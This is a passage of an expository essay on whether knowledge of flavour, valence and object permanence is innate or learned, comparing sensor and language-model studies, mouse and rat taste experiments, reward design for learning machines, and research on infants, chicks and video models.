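The researchers first gave the network 20 features they had chosen to summarise each sensor's electrical behaviour, and it was right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy rose above 95% when they gave it the raw readings and let training determine which features to use, as Neuroscience News' *Electronic Tongue Uses AI to Detect Differences in Liquids* reports. Their summary had evidently left out useful information. Learning also made up for uneven manufacturing. In Das Research Group's *A matter of taste*, Saptarshi Das, who led the work, explains that the sensors need not be identical because the network uses all their readings together.

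This is good evidence that designers need not build in the features a machine uses to tell flavours apart. However, people labelled the samples as watered milk or not, so the network learned a distinction they had already drawn. The experiment does not show that a machine with this tongue would divide liquids into sweet, sour and bitter without labels.

### What text contains about flavour

Language models have the opposite limitation. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models how similar pairs of sensations are and compared the answers with human data. The taste data came from an experiment in which people tried to identify ten solutions, including salt, a salt substitute, sugar, an artificial sweetener, bitter quinine, and mixtures such as acid with sugar. The more often people mistook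 one for another, the more similar the two were:

similarity of x and y = √[(p(x→y) × p(y→x)) / (p(x→x) × p(y→y))],

where p(x→y) is the share of the time that people took x for y. If people call sugar "sweetener" 30% of the time and sweetener "sugar" 40% of the time, and get them right 60% and 50% of the time, the similarity is √(0.12/0.30), or about 0.63.

Each prompt named two flavours and asked for a similarity rating. It also gave three real ratings as examples, always for the same three of the 45 possible pairs. Marjieh and colleagues collected ten answers for each pair, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the human data.

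| Sense | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre (the sound of different instruments) | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the model's ratings account for about 29% of the variation in the human ones, against 85% for pitch. Noise in the human data may explain some of the difference. For consonants, two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.46, so the model did as well as anyone could expect. Nobody calculated this figure for taste, so it is unclear how much higher the taste correlation could have been. The questions about colour and pitch also gave the model more information, because a colour's code and a note's frequency are numbers that already contain much of the answer, while the word "quinine" contains none of it. The taste data had been in print for years,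 so they may have been in the models' training data.

Locke's concession was therefore fair, since text does convey much about which tastes resemble each other, or in Gärdenfors's terms, the rough layout of the taste space. Marjieh and colleagues connect their results with research on people blind from birth, who can have a rich understanding of colour words. Locke would presumably reply that knowing where a colour stands among other colours is not the same as having an idea of it, and correlations cannot settle that.

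Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words on a range of properties, using instructions that psychologists had given to thousands of people. The properties included how strongly people experience what a word names by tasting it, and how good or bad it is. At first the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience".

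The comparison tested whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as another person does. The numbers below are the model's shortfall in standard deviations. A number near zero means the model agrees about as well as a person, and a negative number means it agrees better.

| Model | Training data | Taste | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 2.79 | −0.61 |
| PaLM | Text | 5.46 | −0.17 |
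| GPT-4 | Text and images | 0.05 | −0.79 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Text and images | 5.03 | −0.49 |

All four models judged good and bad much as people do. They matched an individual's judgements better than a second person did, probably because a model's answer resembles an average of many people's answers, and an average is usually closer to each person's answer than another person's answer is. On taste, three of the four were far from human judgements. More broadly, models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on properties unconnected with the senses or movement, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movements of the body.

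GPT-4 matched people closely on taste without having a tongue. Training on images does not explain this. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in visual properties, and human ratings of taste have almost no correlation with ratings of sight. Gemini 1.0 had also learned from images, yet it was nearly as far from human ratings as PaLM. More likely causes are more or better training text, or better use of it. The researchers add that people corrected these models' answers during training and may have passed on some of their own sensory knowledge. They also note that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, so even if language contains the information, it is an inefficient way to get it.

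*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), a smaller study, had a similar result. The larger GPT models' ratings of sensory words came close to human ratings, but every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from one another.

These are all judgements about words, and judging a particular dish is harder. *FoodSense* (2026) describes a model that predicts from photographs of food how people will rate its taste, smell, texture and sound. It was the best of the models compared, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.37 with the human ratings. Photographs contain limited evidence about flavour, since salted and unsalted soup look the same. Sound was among the hardest properties for all the models to predict, and people's ratings of it were also less consistent.

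### Sweet and bitter in mice

The language models predicted well that people call sugar good, but this doesn't show that the models like sugar. Neuroscientists have bypassed the tongue to find out whether animals have to learn to like sugar.

In a mouse, one small area of the taste cortex responds to sweet substances and another, about two millimetres away, responds to bitter ones. Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, used a virus to make the nerve cells in one of these areas sensitive to light, and implanted an optical fibre above it. They could then switch the area on with a laser while the mouse had nothing in its mouth but water. They did three main tests:

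- **Two rooms.** The laser came on whenever the mouse was in one of two connected chambers. Mice with a light-sensitive sweet area came to prefer that chamber, and mice with a light-sensitive bitter area avoided it. When the researchers linked the laser to the other chamber, the preference moved there.
- **Licking.** Thirsty mice stopped drinking plain water when the laser switched on the bitter area. With strong light, some gagged and tried to clean their mouths. Mice that were barely thirsty drank eagerly when each lick switched on the sweet area.
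- **No experience.** The researchers repeated the licking test in mice with a genetic defect that had prevented them from ever tasting sweet or bitter. The two areas had the same effects.

The third test is the strongest evidence for a built-in valence, since these mice had no chance to learn that sweet things are nourishing. Peng and colleagues contrast this with smell, where activating cells does not produce predetermined behaviour.

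Any unpleasant feeling might make a mouse stop licking, so the researchers also tested whether mice perceived the light as a taste. They trained mice to lick when they tasted something bitter or slightly salty and to hold back when they tasted something sweet. Mice dislike bitter and like weak salt, so these mice could not solve the task by sorting good from bad. When the researchers gave them the weak salt solution and shone light on the sweet area, the mice held back as if they had tasted sugar.

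Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, found that the brain's sweet and bitter areas connect to different parts of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and motivation. Using light to activate only the ends of the sweet cells in the amygdala made mice drink more water, and activating the ends of the bitter cells made them drink less. Strong light could reverse the response to a real taste, so that mice rejected a sweetener or accepted bitter quinine.

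The researchers then temporarily silenced the amygdala. The mice no longer sought out stimulation of the sweet area or avoided stimulation of the bitter one, and they lost most of their preference between real sweet and bitter solutions. But they could still identify the tastes. They had learned to taste a drop at a central spout, then go left for sweet and right for bitter or water, and they kept doing this with normal accuracy. In mice, a taste's identity and its valence therefore depend on different parts of the brain.

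Specific nerve fibres link the tongue to the sense that a taste is good or bad. *Neuroscience of taste* describes an experiment by another group, who engineered mice so that the fibres that normally carry sweet signals connected to bitter receptor cells, and those that normally carry bitter signals connected to sweet receptor cells. These mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. Sugar is thus attractive because of where its signal goes, and would repel if the bitter fibres carried it.

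*Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice* (2023) reports that newborn babies suck their lips at sweet solutions and grimace at bitter and sour ones. Because experience can change these reactions, as the paper also reports, a built-in valence is only a starting value.

### Rats that blame the flavour

The best-known way to change whether an animal likes a taste is to make the animal sick. In the 1950s, John Garcia and his colleagues were studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. The rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had learned to associate with the sickness that radiation causes.

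*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) recounts a 1966 experiment in which rats drank water sweetened with saccharin, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Some rats were then made sick with radiation or an injection of lithium, and others received an electric shock to the feet. Later the researchers tested the flavour separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been sick avoided the flavour much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

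The crossover rules out two simpler explanations. If flavour were simply easier to notice, both groups would have avoided it, and if sickness were simply the worse punishment, the sick rats would have avoided everything more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers objecting that it used too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found that shocked rats avoided pellets by size and sick rats by taste.

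The 1966 experiment had no control groups, so there was another possible explanation. Being sick might make a rat wary of any new flavour, and a shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, even if the rat hadn't connected the cue with the punishment. Domjan and a colleague, Van Miller, found that such effects exist but fade fast. Rats were warier of a new flavour 35 minutes after a lithium injection but not six hours after. To rule these effects out, they gave each rat just one pairing of a cue with a punishment. The next day, they gave it the other punishment with no cue, so that all the rats had experienced both. They tested the rats several days later.

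| Cue | Sickness followed the cue | Shock followed the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin flavour | Rats almost stopped drinking | No sign of learning |
| Flash of light | No sign of learning | Rats almost stopped drinking |

The rats had an inductive bias about causes. When a rat tastes saccharin, sees a light and then falls ill, the evidence fits either cue equally well, but the rat links the illness to the flavour. This bias suits an animal whose poisons usually come in its food. Rats can also learn about a flavour when the sickness comes four to six hours later, a delay that prevents learning in other situations. The bias is strong but not absolute, since later researchers got rats to associate a taste with a shock under other conditions. Domjan and another colleague, Gary Gemberling, later found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, using texture instead of light, so experience had little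 time to produce the bias.

### Reward is a machine's valence

Reinforcement learners, which are machines that learn by trial and error, have a direct counterpart to valence. After each action they receive a number, called the reward, and they adjust their behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. If the fruit robot gets 1 for a sweet plum and −1 for a sour one, it will learn to pick sweet plums. If the engineer swaps the numbers, it will learn to pick sour ones just as readily. The engineer has to choose the numbers because nothing about plums determines which are right.

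Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing people's behaviour is not enough to determine their preferences. A robot therefore could not learn the numbers for how good or bad each flavour is just by watching people. Behaviour depends both on what someone wants and on how that person turns wants into actions, which they call the planner, and an observer sees only the combined result. If a woman always chooses a sweet plum over a sour one, the robot cannot tell from her choices alone whether she prefers sweet plums or prefers sour ones and chooses badly.

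| Explanation | Reward for sweet | Reward for sour | Planner | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes sweet plums and acts sensibly | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Sweet |
| She likes sour plums and acts perversely | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Sweet |
| She has no preference and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the sweet one whatever the rewards | Sweet |

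Watching her choose between honey and vinegar, or make a million other choices, will not separate the first two rows. In general, if a planner p turns the reward function R into certain behaviour, define an opposite planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

so the opposite planner with the opposite preferences always produces the same behaviour. By the same kind of reasoning, any preferences at all fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

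Researchers already knew that behaviour does not reveal everything about preferences, but the gaps they knew of are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no choice, so not knowing the scale does no harm. An observer can close other gaps by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different situations, but this one remains because the agent may not be rational.

It also matters for anyone who acts on the answer. If the robot wrongly decides that the woman likes sour plums and serves her one, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin to choose between the plums, the average loss is 1 whichever she prefers. No strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

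### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple explanations answered part of the no-free-lunch argument, since real data turn out to have short descriptions, but it fails here. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes the first row turns it into a program for the second, so the two are almost equally short. The habit explanation is a bigger problem, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a reward of zero.

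For a real person, the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to include all the ways in which people fail to do what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really want must state the size of the distortion in each case, which cannot be determined from their behaviour. A search for the shortest explanation would therefore tend to favour the habit account and others like it. This part of the argument is less secure than the part about minus signs, because it is a conjecture supported by examples and assumes a programming language that is not designed to favour the right answer.

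People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody gets these from observation alone. The very mild assumption that people usually approach what they like is enough to rule out the idea that a woman who avoids sour plums actually likes them. It helps less with a man who finishes a box of chocolates and says he wishes he hadn't. Whether he wanted the chocolates or failed to resist them depends on more detailed assumptions, and people disagree about those.

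Looking inside an agent can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. Wang and colleagues could remove liking and disliking in mice by silencing part of the brain, while leaving recognition intact, so the woman with no preference might well differ inside from the woman with one. But the researchers decided that one signal means "good" because mice lick more when it is on, which relies on the same mild assumption that mice approach what they like.

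### Three ways to avoid writing the reward by hand

Designers have tried to avoid relying on their own judgement to set rewards, for example by imitating evolution. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto put simulated animals in a small world with food and water in different places. An animal could not eat while it was thirsty, and its success depended only on how much of the time it was not hungry. The researchers tried many reward functions, let a new animal learn with each one, and kept the function whose animals were most successful. The best functions took thirst into account, although the measure of success did not. The researchers did not have to specify that water was valuable, but they had still decided that hunger was bad.

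Another way is to derive reward from the needs of a body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward as the amount by which an outcome brings the body closer to its ideal state. Suppose an animal's ideal blood sugar is 100 and its current level is 80. A plum that adds 10 reduces the distance from 20 to 10, so its reward is 10. If the animal is already at 100, the same plum raises the level to 110 and its reward is −10. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, taste provides an estimate of what a food will do to the body, which would explain why an animal enjoys sugar long before digesting it. The built-in parts are the ideal level of 100 and the rule that distance from it is bad.

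Most large AI systems use a third approach, in which people's judgements train a separate network, the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. Their reward model assigns a total reward r to each clip, and assumes that

probability that a person prefers clip A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

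If clip A has a reward of 1 and clip B a reward of 0, the person should choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the people's choices. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for a good one.

The formula contains the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, namely that people usually choose the clip they think better and that their mistakes follow a certain pattern. With −r in place of r on the right-hand side, the same 900 choices would train a robot to avoid backflips. The designers also decide whose judgements to collect, and they must write the instruction to maximise the predicted reward. Language models that rate words as good or bad the way people do could replace the human judges, but the instruction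 to pursue what people call good would still not come from their training text.

### What fits in a genome

Animals get their first rewards from their genes, which can hold only a limited amount of information. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculates this limit in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand or more connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list takes 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its list would need about 58,000 bits, which fits easily in its genome.

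Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argues that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections, and that this limit forces evolution to keep only what is generally useful. He still thinks most animal behaviour is innate, because compact rules can produce a lot of structure. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compressed the connections of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed description. Before any further training, the rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as the originals.

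The size of the genome doesn't rule out innate valence, because, given the wiring rules, marking the five basic tastes as good or bad takes only one bit each, or five bits in all. Innate valence is harder to specify for things that have no receptor.

### Byrnes and Turner on values without receptors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on neuroscience, divides the brain into two parts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). The learning part includes the cortex and amygdala and makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume. Byrnes argues that it starts out with no useful content. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is hard-wired. It has its own simple detectors and sends the learning part the signals that mark events as good or bad.

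The evidence on taste supports part of Byrnes's account. The signal from the tongue reaches the brainstem before the cortex, and rats whose forebrain has been disconnected still accept sweet solutions and reject bitter ones. The mouse experiments are harder to reconcile with the rest of his account. Peng and colleagues stimulated the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the learning part of the brain, in mice that had never tasted sweet or bitter, and the mice already had the right reactions. Wang and colleagues found that these reactions also depended on the amygdala, which is in the learning part too.

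Byrnes can answer that he never denied innate architecture. Genes may determine which regions connect and leave the detailed connections to learning, in which case the route from the sweet area to one part of the amygdala is architecture. But then the architecture of the learning part already encodes that sweet is good, so the two parts are less cleanly separated than he suggests, at least for taste.

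The AI safety researcher Alex Turner draws a stronger conclusion about what genes cannot do, in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022). His argument is roughly this:

1. To make an animal like or fear something directly, the genome must specify where the brain represents it.
2. For sweetness this is easy, because genes build the receptor and can guide its connections.
3. A concept that the animal learns later, such as death or being cheated, forms in a place and a pattern that depend on the animal's own experience.
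4. So the genome cannot attach fear directly to the concept of death. If people fear death, the fear must come from learning, driven by simpler rewards.

The third step is the most doubtful. Learned representations often form in predictable places. People who learn to read develop a region that responds to written words in nearly the same spot in the left half of the brain, although writing is far too recent for evolution to have prepared a place for it. If concepts that our ancestors learned over millions of years formed in equally predictable places, genes could have evolved to connect those places to reward. Turner could reply that a whole region is too coarse a target. The region that responds to written words responds to both "death" and "breath", so connecting all of it to fear would make both words frightening.

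Another objection is that, even if all four steps hold, "directly" excludes little. The genome could build a crude detector for something that usually accompanies the concept, and learning could then produce the concept itself. Byrnes relies on such detectors in the steering part. With a simple circuit that responds to slithering movement, a young animal could learn to fear snakes, even ones lying still, without any gene that refers to snakes.

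Garcia's rats show a further possibility, which is to inherit a rule that a flavour becomes bad if sickness follows it. No gene could list every flavour that might make a rat ill, but the rule can apply even to a flavour that did not exist when the rule evolved, such as saccharin. This works because sickness has its own signals in the body, and the genome can specify how to detect them. Turner's argument is strongest for concepts such as being cheated, for which no such signal is known.

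## Persisting objects: infants, newborn chicks and video models

An adult who sees one of the fruit robot's plums roll behind a crate expects to find it there. Psychologists call this expectation object permanence. Garcia's rats could connect a flavour with sickness because they experienced both, but nobody sees an object while it is hidden, so experience gives only indirect evidence that hidden objects still exist. McCarthy thought a well-designed child would start with the idea. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought children develop it gradually by acting on things. Infants younger than eight or nine months don't search for a toy after somebody covers it, and he took this to mean that they don't yet know it is there.

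### Core knowledge and the rotating screen

Elizabeth Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, argues that six systems of core knowledge appear early in life. Each deals with one subject and works automatically and unconsciously. Cain lists their subjects as objects, places, numbers, the forms of plants and tools, agents, and social beings. Chollet drew on this theory when he chose the priors for ARC. On Carey's similar account, the object system represents things that persist, exist independently of the observer and move along continuous paths. The case for innateness rests partly on experiments with infants and partly on the evolutionary argument that objects behaved the same way throughout our ancestors' history, and that learning about them takes time and can be dangerous.

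Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published the best-known of these in 1985:

1. An infant about five months old faces a screen that lies flat on a table. The screen swings up and over like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees, and back again. This goes on until the infant gets bored and looks away.
2. The experimenter places a block where the rising screen will hide it.
3. In the possible event, the screen swings up, hides the block, and stops when it reaches it.
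4. In the impossible event, somebody secretly removes the block once it is out of sight, and the screen swings through the full 180 degrees.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though its full swing was the movement that had already bored them. A preference for new movements would have made them look longer at the possible event. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that the infants remembered the block and expected it to stop the screen. A control experiment with the block beside the screen supported this interpretation.

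The main criticism of the method is that looking longer may have nothing to do with expectations. In *The Drawbridge Phenomenon* (1999), Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer left out the step that bores the infants. Their infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not a block was in the way, perhaps because it contains more movement. The boring step was meant to remove such preferences, but infants who are only partly bored often prefer what is familiar, and here the familiar movement was the impossible one. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using total looking time. They can get more detail from infants' pupils, and *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) cites an object-permanence experiment in which moment-by-moment measurements showed changes that a total would have hidden.

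Other evidence does not depend on looking. Some five-month-olds reach in the dark to where they remember an object being, which suggests that something other than lacking the idea of a hidden object kept Piaget's infants from searching. But a five-month-old has already had about 1,400 waking hours to learn in, assuming the nine or ten a day that researchers commonly use. To study an animal that has seen almost nothing, psychologists need one they can raise from birth in a controlled place.

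### Chicks raised with one object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first moving thing they see and trying to stay near it, so an experimenter can find out what a chick recognises by watching where it goes.

The psychologist Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a screen on two opposite walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rotated back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. Both objects appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of which were new to the chick. Wood had chosen shapes for which a change of viewpoint could alter the image more than a change of object did, so a chick that matched pixels would often have chosen the wrong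 screen. The chicks spent more time with their own object than with the unfamiliar one across all 12 viewpoint ranges.

Chicks' ability to recognise objects depends on experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with a line drawing failed to recognise it, while chicks raised with a solid version of the same object succeeded. Chicks also fail to build a stable representation of an object that moves too fast or too jerkily.

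### Networks trained on the chick's view

The chick results seem to count against the view that objects are learned, because networks usually train on thousands of kinds of object and a chick sees only one. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested whether this comparison is fair. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a simulated chick with a head camera around it, collecting 80,000 small images for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks. They then trained transformers on these images alone.

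The training used time in place of labels. For each image, the network had to give similar codes to the next two images, which came within 300 milliseconds, and different codes to images from other moments. If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the image's code and the next two codes, it minimised

loss = −log [(e^(s₁/0.5) + e^(s₂/0.5)) / Σ e^(s/0.5)],

where the sum covers all the other images in the batch. Suppose a batch contains the next two images, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two images from other moments, with similarities of 0.1 and 0. The fraction is 11.0/13.2 and the loss is 0.18. If all four similarities were equal, the fraction would be one half and the loss 0.69. This rule says nothing about objects, but it does assume that the scene a moment from now is mostly the scene the chick sees now, which is a weak assumption of persistence.

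Pandey and her colleagues then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its codes to tell the chick's object from the unfamiliar one. They trained the classifier on 11 of the viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth. All the transformers did as well as the chicks or better, though the smallest scored lower than the rest. The transformers still scored well above chance when the classifier was trained on only one range.

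*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with convolutional networks and measured how much of the score came from the architecture. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
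| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

An untrained 34-layer network is already right three times out of four, because each convolutional layer builds in some assumptions about how images are arranged. Training improved it less than it improved the small networks, and the 10-layer network ended up more accurate. In this case, built-in structure and learning partly substituted for each other.

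The networks that learned from time also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Their scores across the 12 viewpoints correlated with the chicks' average about as well as a single chick's scores did, except for the smallest transformer. This is better evidence of a similar process than a matching total score, although some viewpoints may be harder for any learner.

Unlike the chicks, the classifier learned from labels. When Pandey and colleagues replaced it with a decoder trained only on the chick's own object, the convolutional network and three of four transformers still reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. The amount of experience is also hard to compare. The researchers estimate that a brain takes in about ten images a second, or three million in a chick's first week. The transformers trained on only 80,000 images, but went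 through them 100 times, which makes eight million presentations.

The networks also had no control over their visual input. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a stricter comparison, in which an artificial chick has to move around the chamber, become attached to its object without reward and recognise it from new views. The artificial chicks became attached but tended to recognise their object only from familiar views, while nearly all the real chicks also recognised theirs from new ones.

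The variety of views in the chamber seems to matter more than the variety of objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, showed networks 16 new objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained transformers gave similar codes to objects of the same colour. After training on the simulated chick's views of one object, transformers gave similar codes to objects of the same shape. This did not happen when the researchers restricted where the simulated chick could look or move. A chick that walks around one object gets thousands of different pictures of it, so Wood's chamber offered more to learn from than its single object suggests.

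### Video models and impossible events

Recognising an object from a new angle is different from expecting it to still exist when it is out of sight. Researchers test video models for that expectation much as Baillargeon tested infants. They use pairs of videos that are identical except that one shows something physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Instead of looking time, they measure prediction error, which is how far the model's predictions are from what the video shows. They count a larger error on the impossible video as greater "surprise".

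Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. It trains as follows:

1. Hide a large block of a video, usually the same part of the picture throughout.
2. An encoder network turns the visible part V into a list of numbers, f(V). A predictor network p uses this to estimate the list for the hidden part H.
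3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, f̄, computes the actual list for H. Training reduces the difference, ‖p(f(V)) − f̄(H)‖₁.

A model that predicts pixels has to predict the movement of every leaf rustling behind a rolling plum. V-JEPA instead predicts numbers that its encoder has learned to compute from video, which can leave out details that nobody could predict. Researchers test it by giving it the start of a video and comparing the numbers it predicts for the next frames with the numbers it computes from those frames.

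Given a pair of videos, V-JEPA picked out the impossible one 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel-lab, it scored 66% and 62%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, multimodal language models that the researchers asked which video was impossible.

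A smaller version of V-JEPA shows which principles the training taught.

| Principle and test | Untrained networks | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist (IntPhys) | 51.4% | 85.7% |
| Hidden objects persist (InfLevel-lab) | 52.5% | 72.1% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 51.7% | 83.7% |
| Objects need support (GRASP) | 58.4% | 98.1% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 55.3% | 74.9% |
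| Objects move on continuous paths (GRASP) | 55.0% | 65.0% |

Training did not reliably improve the model's performance on collisions, on whether objects keep their colour, or on solidity, the principle that one object cannot pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that such interactions are rare in the training videos, that the model's frame rate is limited, and that it cannot act on objects.

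When the researchers trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, it still scored above 70% on every principle they measured. By the estimate above, a baby has been awake for that long by about two weeks of age. However, the researchers held the total computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the model went through the 128 hours about 2,000 times. When trained instead on short clips of people handling things, such as throwing or uncovering them, the model scored close to chance.

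Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. The evidence supports this for object permanence, at least in simple scenes. V-JEPA had some help, since people filmed its training videos and usually kept the important objects in the picture. For each principle, the researchers also chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score. Because they did this for all the models, it doesn't explain V-JEPA's lead, but it somewhat inflates all the scores.

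### Harder tests

Many of the same researchers soon made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 realistic videos all involve something going out of sight, often because the camera turns away. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle in the way. The ball either rolls straight on, which is possible only without the brick, or bounces off, which is possible only with it. A model therefore cannot succeed by treating one of the movements as generally unlikely.

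| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos, predicts compressed images | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2, predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, language model | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's score fell almost to chance on IntPhys 2. Limited memory may be part of the reason, because objects stay out of sight for longer in this test and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Similarly, an infant who forgot the block would not look longer at the impossible event than at the possible one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show what current models can do.

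Garrido and colleagues had suggested training on video of what infants see. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that training V-JEPA on such video, recorded by head cameras on three children, did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2. The paper concludes that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough.

Several tests from 2026 are designed to identify more precisely what a model has learned. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* points out that researchers usually average prediction error over large parts of the picture, so a high score could come from a difference elsewhere in the scene. It marks where and when evidence of the impossible event is visible, and measures the error only at those places and times. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) provides training videos and tests of permanence and solidity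 in three-dimensional scenes, modelled on psychologists' experiments. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces pairs of videos that can be told apart only by combining sight and sound.

Prediction error may also miss knowledge that a model has. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use the internal activity of VideoMAE, an earlier pixel-predicting model, to sort possible from impossible IntPhys videos. The classifiers relied mostly on two or three directions in that activity. They were trained on 216 labelled videos, so their success is partly due to the labels, but they could not have succeeded unless VideoMAE's activity differed between the two kinds of video. Similarly, Piaget's infants may have known more than their searching revealed.

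### PLATO: a model that starts with the objects cut out

V-JEPA has to learn that videos contain objects. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), by Luis Piloto and colleagues, describes PLATO, a model whose designers supply this information. Each training video shows a simulated scene and comes with masks that mark which pixels belong to which object. PLATO learns to compress each masked object into a short code and stores the codes in a buffer that tracks each object from frame to frame. It then learns to predict the next codes from those in the buffer, so it can learn how objects affect one another.

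PLATO's predictions were worse for impossible events than for possible ones on all five principles that Piloto and colleagues tested, including permanence, continuity and solidity. It learned this from as little as 28 hours of video. Models given the same scenes without division into objects did much worse. The object masks therefore reduced the data PLATO needed, and they may have made solidity easier to learn, because that principle concerns the relation between two objects and PLATO already had a separate code for each. V-JEPA was trained on natural video and tested differently, so a comparison with PLATO is only suggestive.

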